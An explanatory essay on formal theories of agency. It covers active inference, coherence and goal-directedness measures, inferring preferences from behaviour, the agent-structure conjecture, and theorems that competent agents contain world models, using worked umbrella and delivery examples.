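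The utility maximiser updates by conditioning exactly. This can be very expensive, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over every possible state. The active-inference agent considers only a limited family of beliefs and adopts the one with the lowest variational free energy:

F = KL(belief ‖ exact posterior) + surprise at the observation.

The posterior is the distribution that conditioning would give. The surprise doesn't depend on the agent's belief, so minimising F means choosing the permitted belief closest to the posterior. The agent can calculate F without the computationally demanding sum. Suppose the umbrella agent can hold only probabilities in whole tenths. When it sees a clear sky, the exact probability of rain is 0.125 and the surprise is −log₂ 0.48 = 1.059 bits. A belief of 0.1 gives F = 1.063 bits and a belief of 0.2 gives 1.091 bits, so it adopts 0.1. If every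 belief were permitted, it would adopt 0.125, as a Bayesian agent does.

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy. This is the average code length of its future observations under the goal distribution, minus the information it expects those observations to provide about the hidden state. Without the information term, minimising expected free energy is Wentworth's equivalence applied to observations over time, with the logarithm of the goal probability as the utility. Levine points out that a utility maximiser values information only for its effect on later choices, while the active-inference agent values it for its own sake.

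In the umbrella example, looking out of the window before deciding raises the maximiser's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.836, so looking is worth 0.036. If the umbrella is broken and there is nothing to decide, looking is worth nothing to the maximiser. For the active-inference agent, seeing whether the sky is clear provides 0.103 bits of information about rain on average, and the agent values those bits even when the umbrella is broken. With a = 1, it would give up 0.103 units of utility for a look that can't affect anything it does. With a = 10, it would give up only 0.010. The scale a makes no difference to a pure maximiser, but it determines how much utility the active-inference agent will give up for each bit of information, so that agent's preferences over outcomes alone no longer determine its behaviour.

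Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, because the agent can calculate it one step ahead without working out how each observation might help later. How well it works depends on how often information turns out to be useful. The agent with the broken umbrella spends effort on information it can't use, but in an unfamiliar town a habit of looking out of windows will probably be worth the effort.

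### The dark room

The best-known objection to active inference is that an agent seeking only to avoid surprise would shut itself in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. In a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith grants that staying in the room would reduce surprise but concludes that "there's more to life than that." *Cultivating creativity* presents the problem as an alleged limit on how much behaviour predictions and prior beliefs alone can explain.

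The objection is correct about an agent that uses its own forecast as its goal distribution. Its average code length is the entropy of that forecast, so it prefers whichever action has the most predictable outcome. Taking the umbrella scores 0 bits and leaving it scores 0.881, but standing under a garden hose also scores 0, because the agent is certain to get wet.

Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) says the dark room problem rests on a misunderstanding of "surprise". An agent has prior beliefs, some innate and some learned, about the conditions it will be in, such as not being dehydrated or short of blood sugar. Given those beliefs, most agents would find being locked in a dark room highly surprising. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018),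 preferences built into expected free energy solve the problem, since people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. The review similarly says that what an agent minimises differs between species and individuals, so one has to examine each case.

Another answer relies on the information term. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn there, so it goes out to learn something. This explains why an agent would explore, but only while there is something to discover. It doesn't explain why a person who knows the neighbourhood perfectly would still rather be outside. Some defenders say that agents leave because they optimistically expect both information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an agent that expected to spend its life in the dark would seek out dark rooms for the same reason, which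 nobody would call optimism.

The reply about prior beliefs succeeds, but it uses "expect" in two senses. Someone who has spent a year locked in a dark room forecasts, correctly and with near certainty, that tomorrow will be dark. Darkness is no longer surprising under that forecast, yet they still want to leave. The theory can account for this only if their goal distribution stayed the same while their forecast changed. An active-inference agent therefore needs one distribution for what it believes and another for what it wants, just as the umbrella agent needs both probabilities and utilities. Explaining why the prisoner wants to leave also requires independent evidence about the goal distribution, such as how they behaved before they were locked up.

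## When is calling something an agent the shortest account of its behaviour?

The prisoner's past behaviour is evidence about what they want only if some behaviour would count against a proposed goal. If an observer may propose any goal at all, they can find one to fit any behaviour. Suppose someone takes an umbrella exactly when the forecast chance of rain is an odd percentage. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which they follow this rule and 0 to every other. Following the rule then maximises expected utility, whatever the probabilities. The same construction works for any policy that doesn't randomise, and a policy that does randomise maximises a utility function that gives every history the same value. We therefore learn nothing about a policy from the fact that it maximises some utility function over whole histories.

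The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 to argue against the idea that coherence theorems show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) retells his example of a creature that only twitches. The creature maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whichever twitch it actually makes after each history. Money pumps don't help to rule this out, because someone who pays to end up back where they started may have wanted what happened in between. For example, a person who buys a flight to Paris and another one home may have wanted to spend a few days there.

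Grace replies that coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what it does. Suppose an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership gave. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if its choices really come from preferences for better memberships and for saving money, which it weighs differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this, it has a reason to change, and so do its makers to change it. More consistent programs may also outcompete it. Grace expects such changes to make behaviour look more goal-directed on average, because an agent that stops working against itself achieves more. She doesn't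 claim to know how strong the pressure to change is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices.

This is a good reply for anything that already has preferences, but Grace accepts that the coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature without preferences. Shah answers that if we assume an agent cares about fairly simple things, we have already assumed that it has goals. So the observer still needs a way to tell whether a creature has preferences.

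### Goals that save bits

The post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a stricter test. An observer can model anything as a maximiser, but this is only sometimes a good idea. When it is, the behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's earlier idea of the intentional stance, under which we are justified in treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do.

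By the description-length standard, calling something an agent helps only if its goal takes fewer bits to state than a list of its behaviour. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is an odd percentage fails this test, because a utility function that rewards following the rule has to include the rule, and so is no shorter. A good route through a maze passes, because "find the exit" describes it whatever the maze's size, while a list of turnings needs a new entry for every new junction.

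In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws give a better account. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses AlphaGo's moves is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, but its goal can be stated as "win at go". An observer can use that goal to predict its moves only if they can work out which moves are good.

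Shah also reads the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a result about short descriptions. A list of choices between every pair of ten outcomes has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes determines them all. There are infinitely many choices between lotteries over these outcomes, but if an agent satisfies the axioms, ten utilities determine every one.

### Kosoy's measure

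The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a score for how far a policy's behaviour is worth explaining by a goal. For a policy π, it is

g(π) = max over (U, ζ) of [min K(π′) − K(U, ζ)],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that has at least as much expected utility as π, given the utility function U and the prior ζ. The prior says how the world is likely to respond to the agent's actions. K(π′) is the length of the shortest program for π′, and K(U, ζ) stands for the number of bits charged for the pair.

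To calculate the score, the observer proposes a utility function and a prior ζ and works out how well π does by them. The observer then finds the shortest program that does at least as well and subtracts the bits for the pair from its length. The score is the largest difference over all pairs. Because the shortest program need not be π's own, complications that don't help a policy reach the goal can't raise its score. For the prior, Kosoy counts the KL divergence of a universal prior like Solomonoff's from ζ. Dogmatic priors therefore take many bits, so the observer can't explain a strange policy in few bits by saying that the agent is certain any other action would be a disaster.

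Here are three policies with invented bit counts:

| Policy | Proposed goal | Bits for the pair | Bits for the shortest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take or leave the umbrella according to a table of 1,000 coin tosses | Follow the table | 1,010 | 1,000 | −10 |
| Always take the umbrella | Have the umbrella | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Plan the quickest delivery round every day | Finish early, given a map of the town | 340 | 900 | 560 |

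Proposing a different goal doesn't help with the table of coin tosses. A desire to stay dry might take only 40 bits to describe, but always taking the umbrella satisfies that desire better than following the table does, and takes only 10 bits to describe. A short program alone is therefore not a sign of a goal. The delivery driver scores highly because describing what the driver wants and believes takes 340 bits, while the instructions take 900, and no shorter instructions would do as well.

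The umbrella agent is a textbook maximiser, but it would score about zero on Kosoy's measure, because a program that compares the forecast with 20 per cent does just as well and is at most as long as a statement of the agent's utilities. The measure therefore detects a goal only when the goal is hard to reach.

A critic objected that explicit optimisers are short programs. A program could list every possible delivery round, time each one on the map and choose the quickest. It needs the 340 bits for the goal and the map and perhaps 60 more for the search. The shortest policy that does as well as the driver then takes 400 bits instead of 900, and the driver's score falls from 560 to 60.

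The critic made the argument more generally, as a heuristic and not a proof. Suppose a planner comes closer to the best possible policy as some number n increases. Its program has to contain the utility function, the general method and n, but a few bits are enough to specify an n too large for any real computer to use. An almost perfect maximiser can therefore have a very short program and a very low score. But if no computer program can match the best possible policy, as can happen with a Solomonoff-like prior, that policy's score is infinite.

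Kosoy agreed, and said she regarded the version with unlimited computation as a toy model. Her more realistic version starts with the length of a program and adds the memory needed to prepare a policy and to run it, and the logarithms of the times these take, each multiplied by a weight. If each doubling of the time adds one bit, trying 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the total as writing down n bits.

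Suppose memory carries no weight and trying every delivery round takes 2⁶⁰⁰ steps. The search program's total is now 1,000 bits, 400 for its length and 600 for its running time. If the 900-bit program and the pair each need about a thousand steps, their totals are 910 and 350 bits, so the driver's score is again 560. The observer still has to choose the weights for memory and time, which determine how far a slow search can replace a long list of instructions.

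### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of encoding the same record of behaviour. One code describes the system as a device that responds to its inputs by some rule, and the other as an agent pursuing some goal. The device code comes from a Bayes mixture over rules, and the agent code from a Bayes mixture over goals. The observer gives each mixture a prior probability of one half, and every bit by which the agent code is shorter doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

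The experimenters tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's moves themselves, so the results concern only its path and not any mechanism behind it. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules, not counting those with occasional random moves. Described as an agent, it had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a best step towards it, with an unknown error rate. The table shows the code lengths, converted to bits.

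| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| A slow route to the blue balloon | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| 100 random steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1 when it goes straight to the magenta balloon, and about 98,000 to 1 when it takes a slow route to the blue one. The odds are higher for the slow route, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have taken the triangle there. So an agent can make many mistakes and still leave strong evidence of a goal.

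The random path shows a weakness of the method. Listing 100 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 200 bits, which is fewer than either code needs, so neither account is useful. But the method includes no third option, and it gives the device a probability of 0.92.

Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing these small sets of rules and goals with every possible program, but they run into the same difficulty as Kosoy's first version. If computation isn't penalised, one of the devices is a general program that works out the best action for any goal it receives. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most that program's length in extra bits, however long the record is. They suggest using a prior that also penalises slow programs. But if the agent code can still work out the best actions without a penalty, everything may look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty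 on the length of a goal to compensate. The observer has to decide how heavily to penalise computation in each kind of description before comparing the two.

### Scoring predictions instead of length

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how accurately a goal predicts behaviour and do not count the length of the goal's description. For each level of expected utility an agent could reach, they find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actions. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the number of bits this policy saves compared with random guessing.

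In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The predictor's average log loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because its choices are just as unlikely to be an accident.

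Since the goal can be anything, the triviality problem returns if the goal can refer to the agent's own actions. A utility function that rewards following the table of coin tosses predicts every action in the table, and so gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer limit goals to other variables, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese. An observer who leaves out the variable the agent is pursuing may then get a misleadingly low score. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

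The goal with the highest score can also be the wrong one. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal region while wind blew it towards a cliff. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region from one square to four, the goal became easier to reach and the score for pursuing it fell. But the agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better, and the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high.

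Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without choosing a single goal. They take the probability of getting a given policy by picking a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it, and divide it by the probability of picking that policy at random from all possible policies. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between two code lengths. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, so coding a policy directly takes 20 bits. If picking a reward function first gives the policy a probability of 2⁻¹⁵, that code takes 15 bits, and the policy scores 5 bits. Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a trained classifier. In small random environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often.

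### Telling goals from mistakes

Each of these methods assumes something about how an agent turns its goals into actions. People forget umbrellas and misread forecasts, so an observer who wants to know their goals must also work out what mistakes they make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choosing the shortest account does not solve this problem.

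They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, and ask which reward function and planner give the shortest account of it. Since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, no such pair can be more than a few bits shorter than the policy. Several absurd pairs are only a few bits longer than the policy. Suppose the policy of someone who sometimes forgets their umbrella takes 1,000 bits to describe. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

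| What the person wants | How they choose | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Follow the policy, whatever the rewards | 1,010 |
| To do exactly what the policy does | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1,020 |
| To avoid doing what the policy does | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | 1,025 |
| To stay dry | Choose sensibly, but forget things when in a hurry | 1,300 |
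| To get wet | Reverse the rewards, then choose as in the row above | 1,305 |

The last row is the most troubling for an observer. Any account of a person's goals has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The two accounts predict the same behaviour, and converting either into the other takes only a few more bits. This holds for any programming language in which such simple operations have short programs.

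It is only a conjecture that the sensible account in the fourth row is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, and that the policy doesn't contain this information. They point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's problem in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible account is among the shortest, it will be almost the same length as its opposite.

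The ambiguity could matter a great deal to someone who wants to help the person being observed. Every reward function fits the person's policy if we combine it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, the helper's regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the helper already knows the whole policy.

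Kosoy's measure rules out the reversed account by requiring the policy to do well at the proposed goal. Someone who usually stays dry, for example, does badly if the proposed goal is to get wet. But the observer can't learn this requirement from the data and has to assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They infer that people share some of them, because people often agree about one another's motives.

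Even with this requirement, how precisely a high score identifies a goal is an open question. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scores highly enough on two different pairs of utility function and prior, an optimal policy for one pair is nearly optimal for the other. She later said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might be true.

### Which observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind detects an objective property of a system, and that a score shows only how well the observer's model fits the system.

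Not all of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are persuasive. They argue that every mouse in a maze without cheese would count as pursuing cheese, because wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives all these mice a score of zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. These goals predict the mouse's behaviour equally well if the observer never sees a situation in which they would lead to different actions. Code length can break the tie, but which goal has the shortest description depends on the language the observer uses.

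An agent is harder to model when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so observers have to use simplified models that may leave out what explains the behaviour.

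Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal states. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups. They also concede that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. Still, the result suggests that the internal preferences in Grace's reply could be hard to find.

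Orseau and colleagues also think that whether something is an agent depends on the observer. In one of their experiments, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. An observer who assumed that an agent never changes its goal needed 133 bits to describe this path as an agent's and 93 to describe it as a device's, and so would have called the triangle a device. An observer who allowed for occasional changes of goal needed only 44 bits to describe the path as an agent's, and would have called the triangle an agent. The two observers can compare their code lengths because they are describing the same path, and the first has a good reason to adopt the second's shorter account.

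## Must a short program that performs well be built as a Bayesian agent?

Two observers who disagree about whether some behaviour comes from an agent could also look at the program that produces it. *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on LessWrong, asks whether systems that behave like agents must have an agentic internal structure, which usually involves some kind of search. Scott Garrabrant asked this in 2019, and Wentworth returned to it in 2021 and 2022. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, set out what a theorem on the subject would have to contain.

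The conjecture is that a short program can do well in many different environments only if it has a world-model, a planner, and a representation of goals. The world-model starts without information about which environment the program is in and is updated on observations, roughly as a Bayesian would update. The planner proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and the program uses its goals to select among those results. A program that did this exactly would be a Bayesian agent in its mechanism as well as its choices. Altair expects that many looser versions of this structure would also do well.

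### Why the length of the program matters

The conjecture is false if program length is unlimited. Suppose an agent sees each day whether it rains, then decides whether to carry an umbrella the next day. A table can list the right action for every possible record of 1 to 20 days. It needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 rows, and it contains no model, planner or goal. Covering a 21st day would take another 2,097,152 rows. But if the right action is to carry the umbrella exactly when more than a fifth of the days so far were rainy, a program of a few lines can produce the whole table.

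A cap of, say, 10,000 bits excludes the table but allows the program. It also excludes almost every other way of filling in the 2,097,150 rows, because very few long strings have short programs. Any table that a program under the cap can generate must have a pattern that the program exploits. The conjecture is that, in varied enough environments, the only patterns worth exploiting are those that a model, a planner and a goal would produce.

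The delivery driver example shows why a short program that performs well might have to be built as a Bayesian agent. The driver's instructions take 900 bits, but a program that searches for the quickest round takes only 400. A 500-bit cap therefore rules out the instructions and allows the search program. The search program also needs only a new map to work in another town, where the driver would otherwise need new instructions.

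### What Altair hopes to prove

Altair runs every policy in every environment of some class for a certain time and discards the policies that perform badly or have too long a description. He then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. Most terms in this question are still undefined.

| Ingredient | What it stands for | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Environment class | The worlds the policy might face | Which worlds, and how much each one counts |
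| Performance | A single number for how well the policy has done in all of them | The formula for the number |
| Length cap | The longest description a policy may have | The language for describing policies |
| Running time | How long the policy interacts with each environment | Whether time comes in steps or is continuous |
| Degree of agent structure | 0 for a lookup table, 1 for an ideal agent | How to measure anything in between |

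The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum degree of agent structure for each combination of running time, length cap and performance. This minimum would approach 1 as the running time grew, the performance approached the ideal and the cap shrank. Altair lowers the cap only to the length of an ideal agent, because no ten-line program does well in a complicated world. He allows that the minimum might approach 1 only if the three quantities change in a particular order. He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, and he would find a proof of that just as exciting.

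He says that this is not yet a conjecture in the mathematical sense, since a statement with undefined terms is neither true nor false. The degree of agent structure is probably the hardest term to define. One possible measure is the number of bits needed to turn a chosen program that maximises expected utility into the program being tested. This measure would count every very short program as close to the maximiser, because discarding the maximiser and writing the short program from scratch takes few bits.

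Altair considers expected utility the most natural measure of performance. It requires a utility function over the states of the environment and a weight for each environment, and he would try giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The best possible policy by this measure already behaves like a Bayesian agent with those weights as its prior, just as an undominated policy does for some prior in Wald's theorem. The proposed theorem would therefore assume expected utility rather than derive it from short programs, and would show that short programs which score well also work in a certain way. Altair notes that a good score doesn't guarantee this, since a policy can score well without computing any utilities. He suspects that a ranking of environment states alone might be enough to measure performance, but he is unsure how to extend such a ranking to collections of histories.

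### Loops in a finite machine

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a much weaker theorem of this kind. It replaces the length cap with another of Altair's suggestions, which is to keep enlarging the set of tasks until any finite table has too few rows to cover them.

The policies in this theorem are finite-state machines. Each one reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of internal states, and outputs the action attached to the state where it stops. The environments form a sequence in which each contains all the states and goals of the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over every goal and starting point. In the post, one policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster along the sequence.

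The result also holds if the environment stays the same and only the list of goals grows. Suppose a courier has a table with instructions for 1,000 jobs and turns left at every corner on any other job. However long the list of jobs becomes, the courier can complete at most 1,000 more of them, on average, than someone who always turns left. In general, a lookup table outperforms its default action by at most a constant. So if a policy is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action, it can't be a lookup table.

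In a lookup table, all but finitely many inputs lead to the default action. If a policy isn't a lookup table and has finitely many actions to choose from, at least two actions must each result from infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can process inputs of unlimited length only by returning to states it has already visited, so each of those actions must have a loop that leads to it. For example, a machine that carries an umbrella whenever the previous day was rainy has one state for rain and one for dry weather, and each state loops back to itself for as long as that weather lasts. A machine that implements the 20-day table branches each day and then stays permanently in a single default state.

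The post describes this as two "classifying" cycles, although one loop that passes through both kinds of state is enough. Its definition of robustness is stricter than the proof requires. The number of jobs completed has the same order of growth for a policy that completes 90 per cent of them as for one that completes 10 per cent, but the first policy's lead still grows without limit, which is enough to show that it isn't a table.

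The theorem shows that a machine must respond to patterns in its inputs to perform well on an expanding set of tasks. The two-state umbrella machine does this without a planner or a goal, and the post itself describes loops as a long way from agency. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which add a simple form of memory to finite machines, but the post leaves the extension to Turing machines for future work.

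### A causal model from low regret

Other theorems concern the world-model alone. Levine introduces one with a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will keep chilling a room that is already too cold. A controller that still succeeded after any such rewiring would need to keep track of what causes what.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment where outside interventions can change one part while leaving the other mechanisms alone. The agent knows which intervention is in force. If it chooses well under every such intervention, an observer who knows its utility function can work out a causal model of the environment from its choices.

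The method is to find the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose an observer knows the umbrella agent's utilities but not the chance of rain. The observer tells the agent that, with probability α, someone will prevent any rain today. The agent takes the umbrella when α is 0, leaves it when α is 1, and switches at α = 1/3. At that point the overall chance of rain must equal the threshold of 0.2, so (1 − 1/3) × p = 0.2, where p is the chance of rain if no one prevents it. This gives p = 0.3.

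An agent's choices under other interventions reveal which variables cause which. If someone jams the needle of a barometer at "fair", a competent agent ignores the barometer, because the needle doesn't affect the weather. If someone could change the air pressure, which does affect the weather, the agent would take that into account. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the general intuition that, to keep its utility high whatever changes, an agent must allow for the things that affect its utility, the things that affect those, and so on back through the chain of causes.

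If the umbrella agent makes small mistakes, the observer can recover p only approximately. An agent that may lose up to 0.01 in expected utility may switch when the chance of rain is anywhere from 0.19 to 0.21, so the observer's estimate of p can be anywhere from 0.286 to 0.316. Doubling the allowed loss roughly doubles the largest error. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, although the observer may then miss some weak causal links.

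The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under all interventions of this kind on every variable in the environment, and under all random mixtures of them. The best decision must depend on the environment. The decision must not influence the variables that determine its utility, as when carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. Most actions don't meet this condition, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes it. The theorem also applies only to "almost all" decision problems, which excludes finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

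Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for every intervention. The model and the full set of good policies therefore contain the same information. But anyone trying to infer the utility function as well as the model would face the same problem as in separating the umbrella agent's probabilities from its utilities when the utilities may vary with the weather.

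### A predictive model from pursuing goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get a similar result by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the chances of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It is given a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

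Suppose an agent can visit a bus stop as often as it likes, and each time there is a 0.3 chance that a bus is waiting. An observer who doesn't know this chance gives the agent a choice. It can turn left first, and succeed if a bus is waiting on at most r of its next ten visits, or turn right first, and succeed if a bus is waiting on more than r. When r is 2, turning left succeeds with probability 0.38, so a perfect agent turns right. When r is 3, turning left succeeds with probability 0.65, so it turns left. The observer learns from this switch that the typical number of buses in ten visits is 3, so the chance of a bus is about 0.3. Longer sequences of visits give a more precise answer.

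For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error bound is 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Even if the agent guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at the greater depth is at most 0.02. But the relative error can be large for rare events, so an agent may know little about something that happens one time in a million.

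They also show that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need this knowledge. It only has to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state, not how likely that action is to succeed. This is consistent with the umbrella example, where a single decision revealed the chance of rain, because the observer there could vary the chances and knew the utilities.

The assumption about performance is strong. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 for goals of every depth, unless the policy is optimal. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For P = 0.3, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.05, its limit on the error is 0.017,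 compared with 0.067 from the earlier formula. The procedure needs the true probability as an input, so an observer can use it to check what an agent knows but not to learn anything new about the world.

Richens and colleagues found that their method can work even when the agent violates the assumption. They trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

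Their theorem requires the agent to act deterministically and see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. If the agent may randomise, the failure rate must be below one half and the estimate is less precise, but randomising can't completely hide the model. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

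### Having the information and using it

These theorems use only the policy, so they give the same result for any two programs that behave the same way. An observer could recover the 0.3 from an enormous table of the best first action for every goal in the bus-stop problem, just as they could from a program that stores the number and plans with it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Levine likewise points out that the causal theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents the model internally.

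Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that training a general agent takes at least as much information as learning the environment's probabilities. It less clearly answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom they cite as holding that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations, because an agent could have all that information in a form nobody would recognise as a model.

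A length cap does matter here, because the agent's program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of an approximate model of its environment. The procedure for recovering the model is the same for every agent, so adding it to the agent's program gives a program that outputs the model and is longer by only a fixed amount. This sets a minimum on the information the agent's program holds, but doesn't show that any part of the program is devoted to the model.

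The recovered model also differs from the probabilities in Savage's theorem, which may be wrong about the world. The newer theorems assume that the agent succeeds, and they recover the environment's actual probabilities. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standard of its own model, the procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Neither theorem derives a goal, since the observer either knows the utility function or chooses the goals, and neither requires a planner. So they show, at most, that the agent contains the information that would be held in one of the conjecture's three parts.

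As Richens and colleagues point out, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that, under its assumptions, the best controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function may give the same action in every state, so the theorem does not prove that every good controller contains a model, although it is often cited as proof.

### Rules of thumb that do well enough

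Simple rules can beat agents when environments are alike. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end without a map or plan. Lowering the length cap favours this rule, because the rule is shorter than any program with a world-model. The same is true of the program that checks whether the forecast exceeds 20 per cent. The conjecture therefore needs a varied class of environments, and nobody has shown how varied it must be.

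Computing time is another difficulty. The delivery driver's search program is short but far too slow to use, and every shortcut that speeds it up makes it longer. Altair's running time measures how long the policy interacts with the environment, not how long it computes between actions. A theorem that ignored computing time might be true only of programs too slow to use.

A March 2026 post, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, argues that large language models (LLMs) already perform well without being built as agents. In 2019, its author would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly, but didn't see current models doing so. The proposed explanation is that a model contains a huge number of small computations, or circuits, each limited to a fixed number of sequential steps. The circuits overlap, and the output of one can be the input of another. The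 author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, or fewer than a thousand per parameter. If so, a limit on program length that rules out an ordinary lookup table might still allow a compressed collection of heuristics.

As evidence, the post says that LLMs tend to try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failed attempt to make a new plan. It also argues that little information passes from one step to the next, since each word or word fragment the model writes carries only about ten bits. A commenter replied that later steps can also use the network's internal states from earlier steps, and that these states hold far more information. Others pointed out that people also rely on heuristics and have limited short-term memory, and that simple mechanisms can produce reasoning when they work together.

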